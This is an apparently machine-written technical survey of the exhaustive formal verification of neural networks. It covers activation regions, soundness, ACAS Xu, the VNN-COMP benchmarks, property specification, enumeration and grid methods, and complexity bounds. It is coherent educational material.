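# Which AI deployments are small enough for exhaustive formal verification

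## What exhaustive verification of a neural network proves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to computer chips, compilers and operating-system kernels, whose correct behaviour designers can usually specify in advance. Neural networks are a newer and more difficult target. Training sets their behaviour by adjusting thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers what a network will do with a new input. Still, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, regards a trained network as open to formal proof in principle because it carries out a precise sequence of arithmetic steps.

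An exhaustive proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Such sets are usually infinite, so the proof has to handle inputs in groups rather than one at a time.

### The claim

Let f be the function that the network computes: an input x, which is a list of numbers, yields an output f(x), another list of numbers. Let X be a set of allowed inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the verification problem as one assertion:

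x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

The proof establishes that the network's output f(x) lies in Y for every input x in X. The person who wants the proof has to specify both sets. For an image classifier, X might contain all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y the outputs that still rank "dog" highest. For a controller, X might be a range of sensor readings and Y the steering commands below some limit. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside X, and if Y is badly chosen, the proof is valid but doesn't establish a useful property.

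An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the claim. Most tools work by searching for one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes searching for an x in X that violates the property as the dual problem. If the search rules out every possibility, the property holds. The labels for the results confuse newcomers because they refer to this search. "SAT", for satisfiable, usually means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, while "UNSAT" means that none exists and the property holds.

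### Neurons, activation patterns and linear regions

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights and adds a constant to get its weighted input z. It then applies an activation function to z. Verification research deals mostly with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). When z is positive, the neuron is on and outputs z unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Everything else in such a network is linear, so it is the ReLUs' switching between on and off that makes proofs hard, as *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains.

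An activation pattern lists whether each neuron is on or off. The inputs that produce the same pattern form an activation region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that every activation region is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it) and that the network computes a single linear function on it, where "linear" allows for an added constant. A linear region is a part of the input space on which the network computes one linear function. Neighbouring activation regions sometimes share the same function and merge into one linear region, so there are at least as many activation regions as linear regions.

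Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature. In their example network, which has six ReLUs, inputs can produce only seven of the 64 conceivable activation patterns. Depending on the definition, that network has three, four, five or seven linear regions.

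Verification can cover all of X, even if it contains infinitely many points, because those points fall into finitely many pieces and the network is a linear function within each piece. If a piece is bounded and has flat sides, the function takes its largest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to verify the whole piece.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

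y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 1.

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.2, where X is the unit square and Y is the set of numbers up to 1.2. The two weighted inputs are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each runs from −1 to 1 over the square, so each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. The switching lines, x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂, are the square's diagonals and cut it into four triangles, one for each on/off pattern.

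| z₁ neuron | z₂ neuron | Corners of the triangle | y on the triangle | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | (0, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | (0, 1), (1, 1), (½, ½) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | (0, 0), (1, 0), (½, ½) | x₁ − x₂ | 1, at (1, 0) |
| on | on | (1, 0), (1, 1), (½, ½) | 2x₁ − 1 | 1, along the edge x₁ = 1 |

The triangles cover the square and y never exceeds 1 on any of them, so the maximum is exactly 1. This proves y ≤ 1.2. The same table shows that y ≤ 0.9 is false, because (1, 1) is a counterexample. The four linear functions all differ, so activation regions and linear regions coincide in this network.

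### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Checking each of the four triangles is both sound and complete.

A simpler argument is that neither ReLU can output more than 1 on the square, so their sum is at most 2. This does not settle whether y ≤ 1.2. The bound is loose because z₁ reaches 1 only at (1, 1) and z₂ only at (1, 0). A tool that relied on this argument alone would have to return "unknown". It would be sound but incomplete, and many practical methods give up completeness in this way to gain speed. Liu and colleagues also count a false alarm, in which the solver reports a violation although the property holds, as a failure of completeness.

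An unsound "proved" is more serious than an "unknown", because it may put a faulty system into service, while an "unknown" only takes up time. VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verification tools, accordingly gives ten points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for an incorrect one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, looks for extremes near the samples, and reports that a property holds when the extremes it has found stay within the limit. These verdicts may well be right nearly every time, but they are not proofs, and the tool's developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

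### Why tests and statistics fall short of proof

Bollig gives two networks of identical shape, each with two inputs and three ReLUs. The first computes exactly the larger of its inputs. The second has less tidy weights. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), all close to the larger input, but it returns 107.9 for (100, 0). Someone who ran only the first three tests could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network always returns roughly the larger input.

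More tests reduce the risk of such a surprise but don't remove it. For example, the claim y ≤ 0.99 for the two-neuron network is false, but it fails on only about 0.5% of the square, nearly all of it in a thin strip along the edge x₁ = 1. If a tester draws 100 inputs at random, there is a 60% chance that all of them pass.

Statistical guarantees quantify the uncertainty that sampling leaves. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that estimates what share of a network's internal states leads to undesired behaviour. With about 20,700 queries, the estimate is within five percentage points of the true share, at 99.9% confidence. This is useful for estimating how often a system misbehaves, but it cannot distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from zero. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger guarantee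 in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. They assume a probability distribution over the inputs and compute proven bounds on the probability that the output is safe. These bounds hold only for the assumed distribution, which the inputs in a real deployment may not follow if there is an adversary or the weather is different.

The weaker guarantees are attractive because they scale better. NNV, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, includes a sampling-based mode because it handles large networks and large input sets better, but its developers state that this mode provides only probabilistic guarantees. That is a sensible compromise for many products, but it is not a proof over all of X.

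### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a recurring case throughout the field. It advises an aircraft whether and how sharply to turn. It was designed around a table of scores that takes more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for current avionics according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). An array of 45 neural networks approximates the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading and the two speeds), 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft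 lose vertical separation. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to show that no faulty behaviour exists. They proved, for instance, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a specified set of situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. Across all their properties, solver runs took from seconds to days.

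### Local properties and whole-domain properties

A local property covers only inputs close to one chosen input. The standard example is local robustness, which means that changing the input values by at most ε each does not change the network's decision. A whole-domain property must hold over the entire range in which the system is meant to operate.

Local properties are easier to verify because fewer activation patterns are possible. In the two-neuron network, suppose y ≤ 1.2 must hold only near the point (0.9, 0.4), with each input varying by up to 0.1 in either direction. Then z₁ stays between 0.1 and 0.5 and z₂ between 0.3 and 0.7, so both neurons are always on. The other three patterns cannot occur, which leaves only the case y = 2x₁ − 1 to check.

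Research has concentrated on local robustness partly to limit computation, but also because broader properties are hard to define. To prove that a classifier recognises dogs, someone would first have to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could do this would probably not need the network. Local robustness avoids the problem by taking one labelled picture as given. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) likewise notes that full functional specifications are often impractical in such settings, while robustness remains well defined. Robustness proofs are narrow, however, because proving robustness for a thousand photographs does not prove it for the next one.

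Broader claims are possible when the inputs are physical quantities. The ACAS Xu properties cover large parts of the state space, though most don't cover all of it. The cersyve problems in the 2026 competition require proof that a safety certificate for a control system holds at every state within fixed bounds. These systems have two to six state variables.

A robustness property can also cover the whole domain if it requires any two sufficiently similar inputs to produce similar outputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls this a relational property because it compares two runs of the network. Katz and colleagues encoded it with two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and in 2017 they could prove it only for small networks.

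### A network alone and a network in control

All the claims so far concern one pass through the network. When a network controls a physical system, its output changes the system's state, and the new state becomes the next input. Ladner and colleagues distinguish open-loop verification, which checks a network's outputs for a given set of inputs, from closed-loop verification, which might check whether a car under the network's control keeps a safe distance over some period. A closed-loop proof therefore needs a mathematical model of the car as well as the network, and it applies to the real car only to the extent that the model is accurate.

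A proof that the ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dead ahead covers only the network's advice. It is easy to overlook that the proof doesn't show whether an aircraft following that advice will avoid a collision, a question Katz and colleagues left to future work.

### Three measures of size

Parameter count, the usual measure of a network's size, is a weak predictor of whether a proof is feasible. Three other quantities predict it better.

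The effective input dimension is the number of inputs that vary in the property. It may be far smaller than the number of inputs the network has, and it need not grow with the network. ACAS Xu has about 13,000 parameters per network and an effective input dimension of five. The same competition includes image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, and their effective input dimension is also five. (Usage varies here too: *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) applies a similar name to the number of input directions that noticeably affect the result.)

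A ReLU neuron is unstable if some allowed inputs turn it on and others turn it off. Tools detect stability by computing limits on z. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a neuron as active if its lower limit is above zero, inactive if its upper limit is zero or less, and unstable otherwise. Loose limits can make a neuron look unstable when no allowed input switches it. With U unstable ReLUs, an exact method may in the worst case have to consider 2^U patterns, a bound given in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025). Each neuron that a tool can show to be stable halves this bound. The two-neuron network has U = 2 on the full square, which gives its four cases, and U = 0 near (0.9, 0.4).

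The horizon is the length of time, or number of control steps, that a proof covers. A proof about a single ACAS Xu advisory covers one step, while a proof that two aircraft never collide has to follow every possible sequence of advisories and movements until the encounter ends.

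## Stating the property and counting the inputs it must cover

A safety requirement usually starts as a sentence, such as "the aircraft stays on the runway" or "the chatbot admits to being a chatbot", but a verifier needs a range for every input and inequalities on the outputs. The choice of ranges and inequalities determines how useful the proof will be and largely determines how much computation it will take.

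### From a sentence to inequalities

Collins Aerospace contributed to VNN-COMP three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. Ladner and colleagues describe the three kinds of property the company wrote, since no tool can check that "the estimates are reasonable". An if-then property requires the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. A robustness property lets between 2 and 16 readings deviate by 5% to 40% from a recorded case and limits how much the estimate can change. A monotonicity property requires the estimate to move in only one direction as readings shift.

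Verification tools search for counterexamples, so the file they read has to describe a violation. ACAS Xu gives the advice with the lowest score. To prove that it never advises "clear of conflict" in some situation, the engineer asks for an input where that advice's score is no higher than any of the other four, which means four inequalities must all hold at once. For an image classifier with ten classes, a violation means that any one of the nine wrong classes scores at least as high as the right one, so the file lists nine alternatives. If the engineer forgets one, the tool may return a valid proof that doesn't rule out that mistake.

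### Counting what varies

An input counts towards the effective input dimension if the lower and upper limits of its specified range differ. In benchmarks from the 2026 competition, this count can differ widely from the number of parameters.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Taxiing aircraft, with an image generator in place of the camera | 203,000 | 4 |
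| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values |

The largest lattice network has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but only two inputs. Many of its weights are zero, because its designer stacked several separate computations into one fully connected network. All 18 VGG16 properties use the same network of 138 million parameters. Some allow only a single pixel to vary, while others allow all 150,528 numbers in the image (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) to vary.

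The count therefore has to come from the property itself, because a summary table can mislead even when experts compile it. Ladner and colleagues list 792 inputs for a benchmark on sheared handwritten digits, but each property fixes the digit and varies only the values that describe the shear. If the images are the usual size, 784 of those inputs would be fixed pixels and only eight would vary.

The way an engineer encodes a property can also increase the number of inputs to cover. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. Only one number varies in each case, but the competition version records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement and lets all 5,376 values vary independently within those limits. The resulting box contains many images that no camera position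 could produce. A proof over the box is still sound, but it is harder to obtain than necessary, and a counterexample may be one of these impossible images.

### Putting an image generator in front of the controller

Pixel ranges are a poor way to state the property for a controller that works from camera images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on the wing. Its input is an image of 8 × 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers. The requirement concerns only the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. Ranges for these are easy to write down, but nobody can write down pixel ranges that contain every image of a runway and little else.

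They solved this by training a second network to draw the images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and the two improve by competing. Here the generator receives the aircraft's two state variables and two further numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The researchers then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs, so methods for low-dimensional controllers apply to it.

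The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it applies to the aircraft only if these include what the camera will see. The generator was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) list further simplifications that made the problem tractable in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The images were simplified from 200 × 360-pixel colour originals, and a smaller network that imitates the first generator replaced it. Katz, Corso and colleagues also narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced flawed images near the edges.

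They measured how good the assumption was by computing, for each training image, the distance to the nearest image that the generator can draw. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white. With this check, they found that one candidate generator drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have been valid only for a runway without dashes. But the measure compares the generator only with its own training images, so it doesn't test whether the generator covers rain, dusk or a different airport. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

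A range of latent values also corresponds to no clear range of physical conditions because, as *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) points out, a GAN's noise inputs have no direct physical meaning. The paper's own image generator takes physical quantities such as lighting instead, so an engineer can say which conditions the proof covers. Its images of a road with an obstacle were also more faithful, scoring 0.823 on a measure of structural similarity to colour simulator images it had not been trained on (1 means identical), against 0.489 for a GAN with 130 times as many parameters. However, the paper states that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces.

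The competition's cGAN benchmark looks similar, but it checks whether two networks trained together are consistent with each other. The generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, with four more inputs for the surroundings, and the discriminator estimates the distance from the picture. A proof shows that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. It doesn't show that the vehicle would look that far away to another observer, and the benchmark doesn't include a driving controller.

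### Boxes around sentences

Text poses a different problem because sentences are discrete. Slightly changing a photograph's pixel values produces another image, though perhaps a noisy one, but there is no sentence halfway between two sentences. The usual remedy is an embedding, a function that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar numbers. The safeNLP benchmark applies this to two requirements, that a system recognise when a user asks whether it is human and that it recognise medical questions.

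Its developers took each relevant sentence and generated variants of it by changing characters, changing words or rephrasing it with a language model. They embedded all the variants as points in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box around them. The property is that a classifier with 128 ReLUs puts every point in the box in the right class. The competition used 1,080 such boxes and allowed 20 seconds for each. The proof does not cover the much larger language model that computes the embedding.

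Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between such a box and the set of all paraphrases the embedding gap. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, and according to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), a small enough box around a single sentence may contain no other valid sentence. Casadio and colleagues measured the gap by generating new variants and counting how many landed in a box. A tool verified 88.67% of the tiny cubes around each sentence for the question about being human and 97.86% for the medical questions, but the cubes contained only 1.95% and 0.09% (10 of 11,209) of the new variants, respectively.

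Boxes drawn around generated variants contained far more of the new variants, 47.67% and 28.74% at best, but were harder to verify. For the question about being human, the verifier Marabou could verify only 11.69% of these boxes on a network without special training, although training the network on the boxes raised the share. Even with the best boxes, most new variants fell outside every box. Coverage of the questions people actually ask is probably lower, because the new variants came from the same kinds of automatic edits as the boxes, and people rephrase questions more freely.

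A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. A language model that was asked to rephrase a question about whether the user was chatting to a human produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the embedding of that sentence lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, moved the boxes deeper into the network. They studied classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content, and drew boxes around the values in the last layer before the final decision. What remains to verify is a weighted sum followed by a function that always increases. The lowest score in a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ then follows from one formula:

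lowest sum = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where wᵢ are the weights and b is a constant. The cost grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, so a high effective input dimension is harmless when nothing can switch. The difficulty lies in what the box represents. For a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, a box drawn around 9,900 harmful prompts contained only 23% of 100 further harmful prompts. None of the boxes passed for any of the three classifiers tested. This was not just because of empty space in the boxes, since some of the harmful prompts used to build them already scored below the threshold.

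### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

The property must then be written in a file, usually in VNN-LIB, the format most tools read. Until 2026, the format's limits shaped what people verified. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, criticised it because a property could refer to only one network. Users worked around such limits by altering the network. For example, the property in the taxiing benchmark compares the controller's output with a linear function of its input, so connections had to be added to carry the input through to the output.

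*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the format, in which a property can involve several networks, several inputs and outputs per network, and values inside a network. A property can also declare that two networks are copies of each other, as monotonicity and whole-domain robustness require, or that they have the same structure but different weights, as when comparing a network before and after compression. When two networks are declared copies, tools can reuse results about one for the other. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu that exist only in the new format.

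Comparing two runs also increases the number of inputs to cover. If all five of ACAS Xu's inputs can vary, there are six varying numbers when one input may differ between the runs and ten when all five may differ.

The new format also requires each specification to declare the type of number the network uses, such as 32-bit floating point. Declaring "real" instead lets the tool reason as if the computer never rounded, but Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the result may then be unsound for the running software. Conditions can still use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or". If a power-grid property involves sines and cosines, engineers have to build those functions into the network.

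### When trying every input is enough

Before using any of these tools, it is worth checking whether a computer could try every input. Digital sensors deliver a limited number of bits, so there are finitely many possible inputs. If b bits can vary, there are 2ᵇ cases.

| Inputs | Cases | Time at a billion evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Three 8-bit inputs | 2²⁴, about 17 million | 0.017 seconds |
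| Four 8-bit inputs, or one 32-bit input | 2³², about 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| Three 16-bit inputs | 2⁴⁸, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 days |
| Four 16-bit inputs | 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| Five 16-bit inputs | 2⁸⁰, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

A billion evaluations a second is realistic for small networks. For a network the size of ACAS Xu's, that rate requires about 13 trillion multiplications a second, which a modern graphics processor can perform. VGG16 is far too large to evaluate at that rate.

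Where enumeration is feasible, it has advantages over more sophisticated methods. It works for any activation function, and anyone can repeat it. It also runs the actual program, rounding included, so the result doesn't depend on a mathematical model that could differ from the software. The engineer should check that the network receives no inputs beyond those enumerated, such as a value stored from the previous step.

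Low precision inside the network doesn't help if there are too many possible inputs. In the competition's traffic-sign classifiers, most or all of the weights are +1 or −1, and the classifier with the smallest input takes a colour image of 30 × 30 pixels. If each of the image's 2,700 values can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3²⁷⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 1,289 digits.

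Enumeration can also establish how a learned policy behaves over time, if the whole system has finitely many states. Suppose a network controls a lift in a building with 20 floors, and the state consists of the floor, whether the door is open, one of three directions of travel, and which of 20 call buttons are lit. That makes about 126 million states. A program can run the network once in each state, record every state that could come next, and search for a path from a starting state to a forbidden one, such as moving with the door open. If it finds no such path, the lift will never reach a forbidden state, provided the list of next states is right. A larger network only makes each evaluation slower, whereas 20 more buttons would multiply the number of states by about a million.

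### Dividing continuous inputs into a grid

When the inputs are continuous, or too fine to enumerate, a grid of sample points can still give a proof if something limits how far the output can change between them. A Lipschitz bound L does this: if no input changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most Lδ. Suppose the requirement is f(x) ≤ c and each of d inputs has a range of width w. Divide each range into k equal parts, which makes kᵈ cells, and evaluate the network at the centre of each. No point in a cell differs from the centre by more than w/2k in any input. The requirement therefore holds throughout the cell if

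f(centre) + L·w/2k ≤ c.

The value of k depends on the limit to be proved and on the Lipschitz bound, and a tighter bound can make k much smaller. For the two-neuron network from the previous section, multiplying one limit for each layer gives an easy bound of L = 4. The highest value at any cell centre is 1 − 1/k, so the method proves y ≤ 1 + 1/k. Proving y ≤ 1.2 takes five parts per input, or 25 cells, and proving y ≤ 1.01 takes 100 parts, or 10,000 cells. With the network's true limit, L = 2, a single cell is enough to prove y ≤ 1, because y is 0 at the centre of the square and no input can move by more than ½.

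Whatever bound is used, the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input's range is divided into 100 parts, two inputs need 10,000 evaluations and five need 10¹⁰, which take ten seconds at a billion evaluations a second. Ten inputs need 10²⁰, which take about 3,200 years at the same rate. Halving the width of each cell multiplies the number of cells by 4 for two inputs, by 32 for five and by about a billion for thirty.

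Researchers often grid only the few variables that matter most and run a verifier on each cell. Katz, Corso and colleagues divided each of the taxiing aircraft's two state variables into 128 parts, giving 16,384 cells, and computed the smallest and largest steering command possible in each cell over all the image generator's latent values. This made the continuous problem finite, like the lift problem. They marked the cells off the runway as unsafe, then marked every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one. The cells left unmarked are proven safe, but only for images the generator can produce. Some marked cells may also be safe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

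The number of cells only partly determines how long verification takes. Akinwande and colleagues used a 100 × 100 grid for a car that brakes for an obstacle, and settling all 10,000 cells took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The average was about six minutes per cell, but the last fifth of the cells took about 880 of those hours.

### Properties that miss the hazard

Every method so far checks only the property written in the file, and it is easy to write the wrong one. A common mistake is to cover only the neighbourhoods of test points and then describe the system as verified. One image classifier in the 2026 competition has a "certified accuracy" of 66%, which means that for 66% of 10,000 test pictures, a tool proved that the classifier gives the right answer for every image within a small distance of the picture. This figure is a good estimate of how often such a proof would succeed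 on similar pictures but, as with any local property, it does not guarantee the right answer on the next picture.

The neighbourhoods can also be too small to matter. MetaRoom's example camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, and a camera on a working robot will shake by more than that. A proof at this scale helps compare tools but offers little to someone who wants to deploy the robot.

A worse mistake is to leave out the inputs that cause accidents. The harmful-content boxes of Kezins and colleagues come from examples of toxic language, so they provide no guarantee about requests for help with self-harm or weapons. Earlier work on the taxiing aircraft looked for small pixel changes that would steer it off the runway. As Katz, Corso and colleagues note, such noise doesn't capture changes in lighting or skid marks on the tarmac. A controller could be provably robust to all such noise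 and still leave the runway because of a skid mark.

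## Estimating cost from worst-case theory

The numbers of layers, neurons and varying inputs give a rough estimate of how much computation verification will need, before anyone runs a solver. Complexity theory studies how running time grows with problem size, usually for the hardest problem of each size. For ReLU networks, it gives an upper limit on the computation a complete verifier needs and strong evidence that no algorithm can do much better on every network.

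### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Finding a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

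The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes every clause true. In the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c), each bracket is a clause. Verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT because any such formula can be turned into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 competition does this with a single hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the formula above, the first output can be

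y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1).

Each clause has one ReLU. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the ReLU outputs 1 when its clause is false and 0 when its clause is true, so y₁ reaches 1 only if both clauses are true. For example, with a = b = 1 and c = 0, the second clause is false and y₁ is 0.

However, a = b = c = ½ also gives y₁ = 1, and setting every input to ½ would appear to solve any 3-SAT formula. A second output, y₂, rules this out by summing x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs x. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses this term because it is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. When all three inputs are ½, y₂ is 1.5. A counterexample needs y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so it has to be a true solution of the formula.

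According to Ladner and colleagues, a formula with v variables and c clauses needs c + 2v hidden neurons. The example needs eight, and the benchmark's largest formulas, with 100 variables and up to 500 clauses, need at most 700. Half of the 100 formulas have a solution, and because the benchmark's author knows which ones, the problems can also expose bugs in verifiers.

Katz and colleagues stated the NP-completeness result in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two flaws in the proof. The component meant to keep inputs close to 0 or 1 accepted everything in between as well. The proof also treated an input as the solution to be checked, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange repaired both flaws, the second by guessing the on/off state of every ReLU instead of the input. Once these states are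 fixed, all the constraints are linear, so linear programming can solve the problem in polynomial time.

The repaired proof also shows that each pattern needs at most one linear program, so the limit of 2^U patterns gives a first estimate of the running time. If each program takes a millisecond, verification takes at most about 17 minutes with 20 unstable neurons, 12 days with 30 and 35 years with 40.

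Simplifying the network helps little in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) with one hidden layer and one output, and also when all weights and constants come from only three values. A smaller input set doesn't help either. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves hardness for any input set that contains even a tiny ball. In practice, shrinking the set often makes neurons stable, as it did in the two-neuron network, but in a worst-case network all the switching lines can run through that ball.

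### Counting linear regions

The limit 2^U doesn't depend on the number of inputs. When few inputs vary, most on/off patterns are impossible, so the limit can be lowered. In a network with two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a line, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. Two lines make four pieces, as in the two-neuron network. Fifty lines make at most 1,276 pieces, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) patterns that the first limit allows for fifty neurons.

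With d inputs, the number of pieces is at most of order n^d. Inside each piece the first layer is linear, so the neurons of the second layer again switch along flat boundaries and cut the piece into at most about n^d smaller ones. Each further hidden layer multiplies the limit by n^d again. The number of linear regions is therefore at most of order

n^((ℓ−1)d),

where n is the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer and ℓ is the number of layers. This count of layers includes the output layer but not the inputs, so there are ℓ − 1 hidden layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, turn the argument into a complete verifier. Their algorithm lists the regions layer by layer and solves a linear program on each one for every condition on the output.

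An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers of 50, so n = 50, ℓ = 7 and d = 5. (Katz and colleagues count the inputs as a layer, so they describe the same network as having eight.) The leading term is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Listing that many regions at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10³⁴ years. A more careful count replaces 50⁵, about 312 million, with 2.4 million, the most pieces that fifty boundaries can cut five-dimensional space into, but this still allows 1.8 × 10³⁸ regions over six layers.

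The same 300 neurons give very different limits depending on how they are arranged and how many inputs vary:

| Inputs that vary | One hidden layer of 300 | Six hidden layers of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 90,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 9.3 × 10⁵⁰ |

The formula gives only the leading term and omits constant factors. For a network with 30 inputs and 300 neurons in six layers, it gives more than 10³⁰⁵ patterns, which is useless because 300 neurons have only 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰. An engineer should compute both limits and use the smaller.

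### Whether a better algorithm could remove the exponent

Listing every region is a crude method. Ideally, an algorithm would instead run in time g(d) × (size)^c, where c is a constant and g can be any function, even an exponential one. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. For n = 1,000 and d = 5, a running time of 2^d × n² means 32 million steps, while n^d means 10¹⁵.

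Froese and colleagues show that verification almost certainly has no such algorithm. They start from the puzzle of choosing one person from each of k teams so that all the people chosen know each other. Trying all combinations takes about n^k steps for teams of n people, and researchers know of no way to get k out of the exponent.

The proof then uses a network with one hidden layer and one input per team. Each person has a number, chosen so that the sum of two people's numbers identifies the pair. Each input contributes up to 1 to the output when it is close to the number of someone in its team. Each pair of inputs contributes up to 1 more when their sum is close to that of two people who know each other. With three teams, the output reaches 6 if a suitable trio exists and never exceeds 5 otherwise. Adding people adds neurons but not inputs, whereas the 3-SAT encoding needs an input for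 every variable. A verifier that was fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs would therefore solve the team puzzle efficiently.

Verification is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the input dimension. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain increasingly difficult problems, and researchers believe that the hardest problems in each class are not fixed-parameter tractable. The team puzzle is W[1]-hard, as is verifying a network with one hidden layer, and each additional hidden layer raises the class by one.

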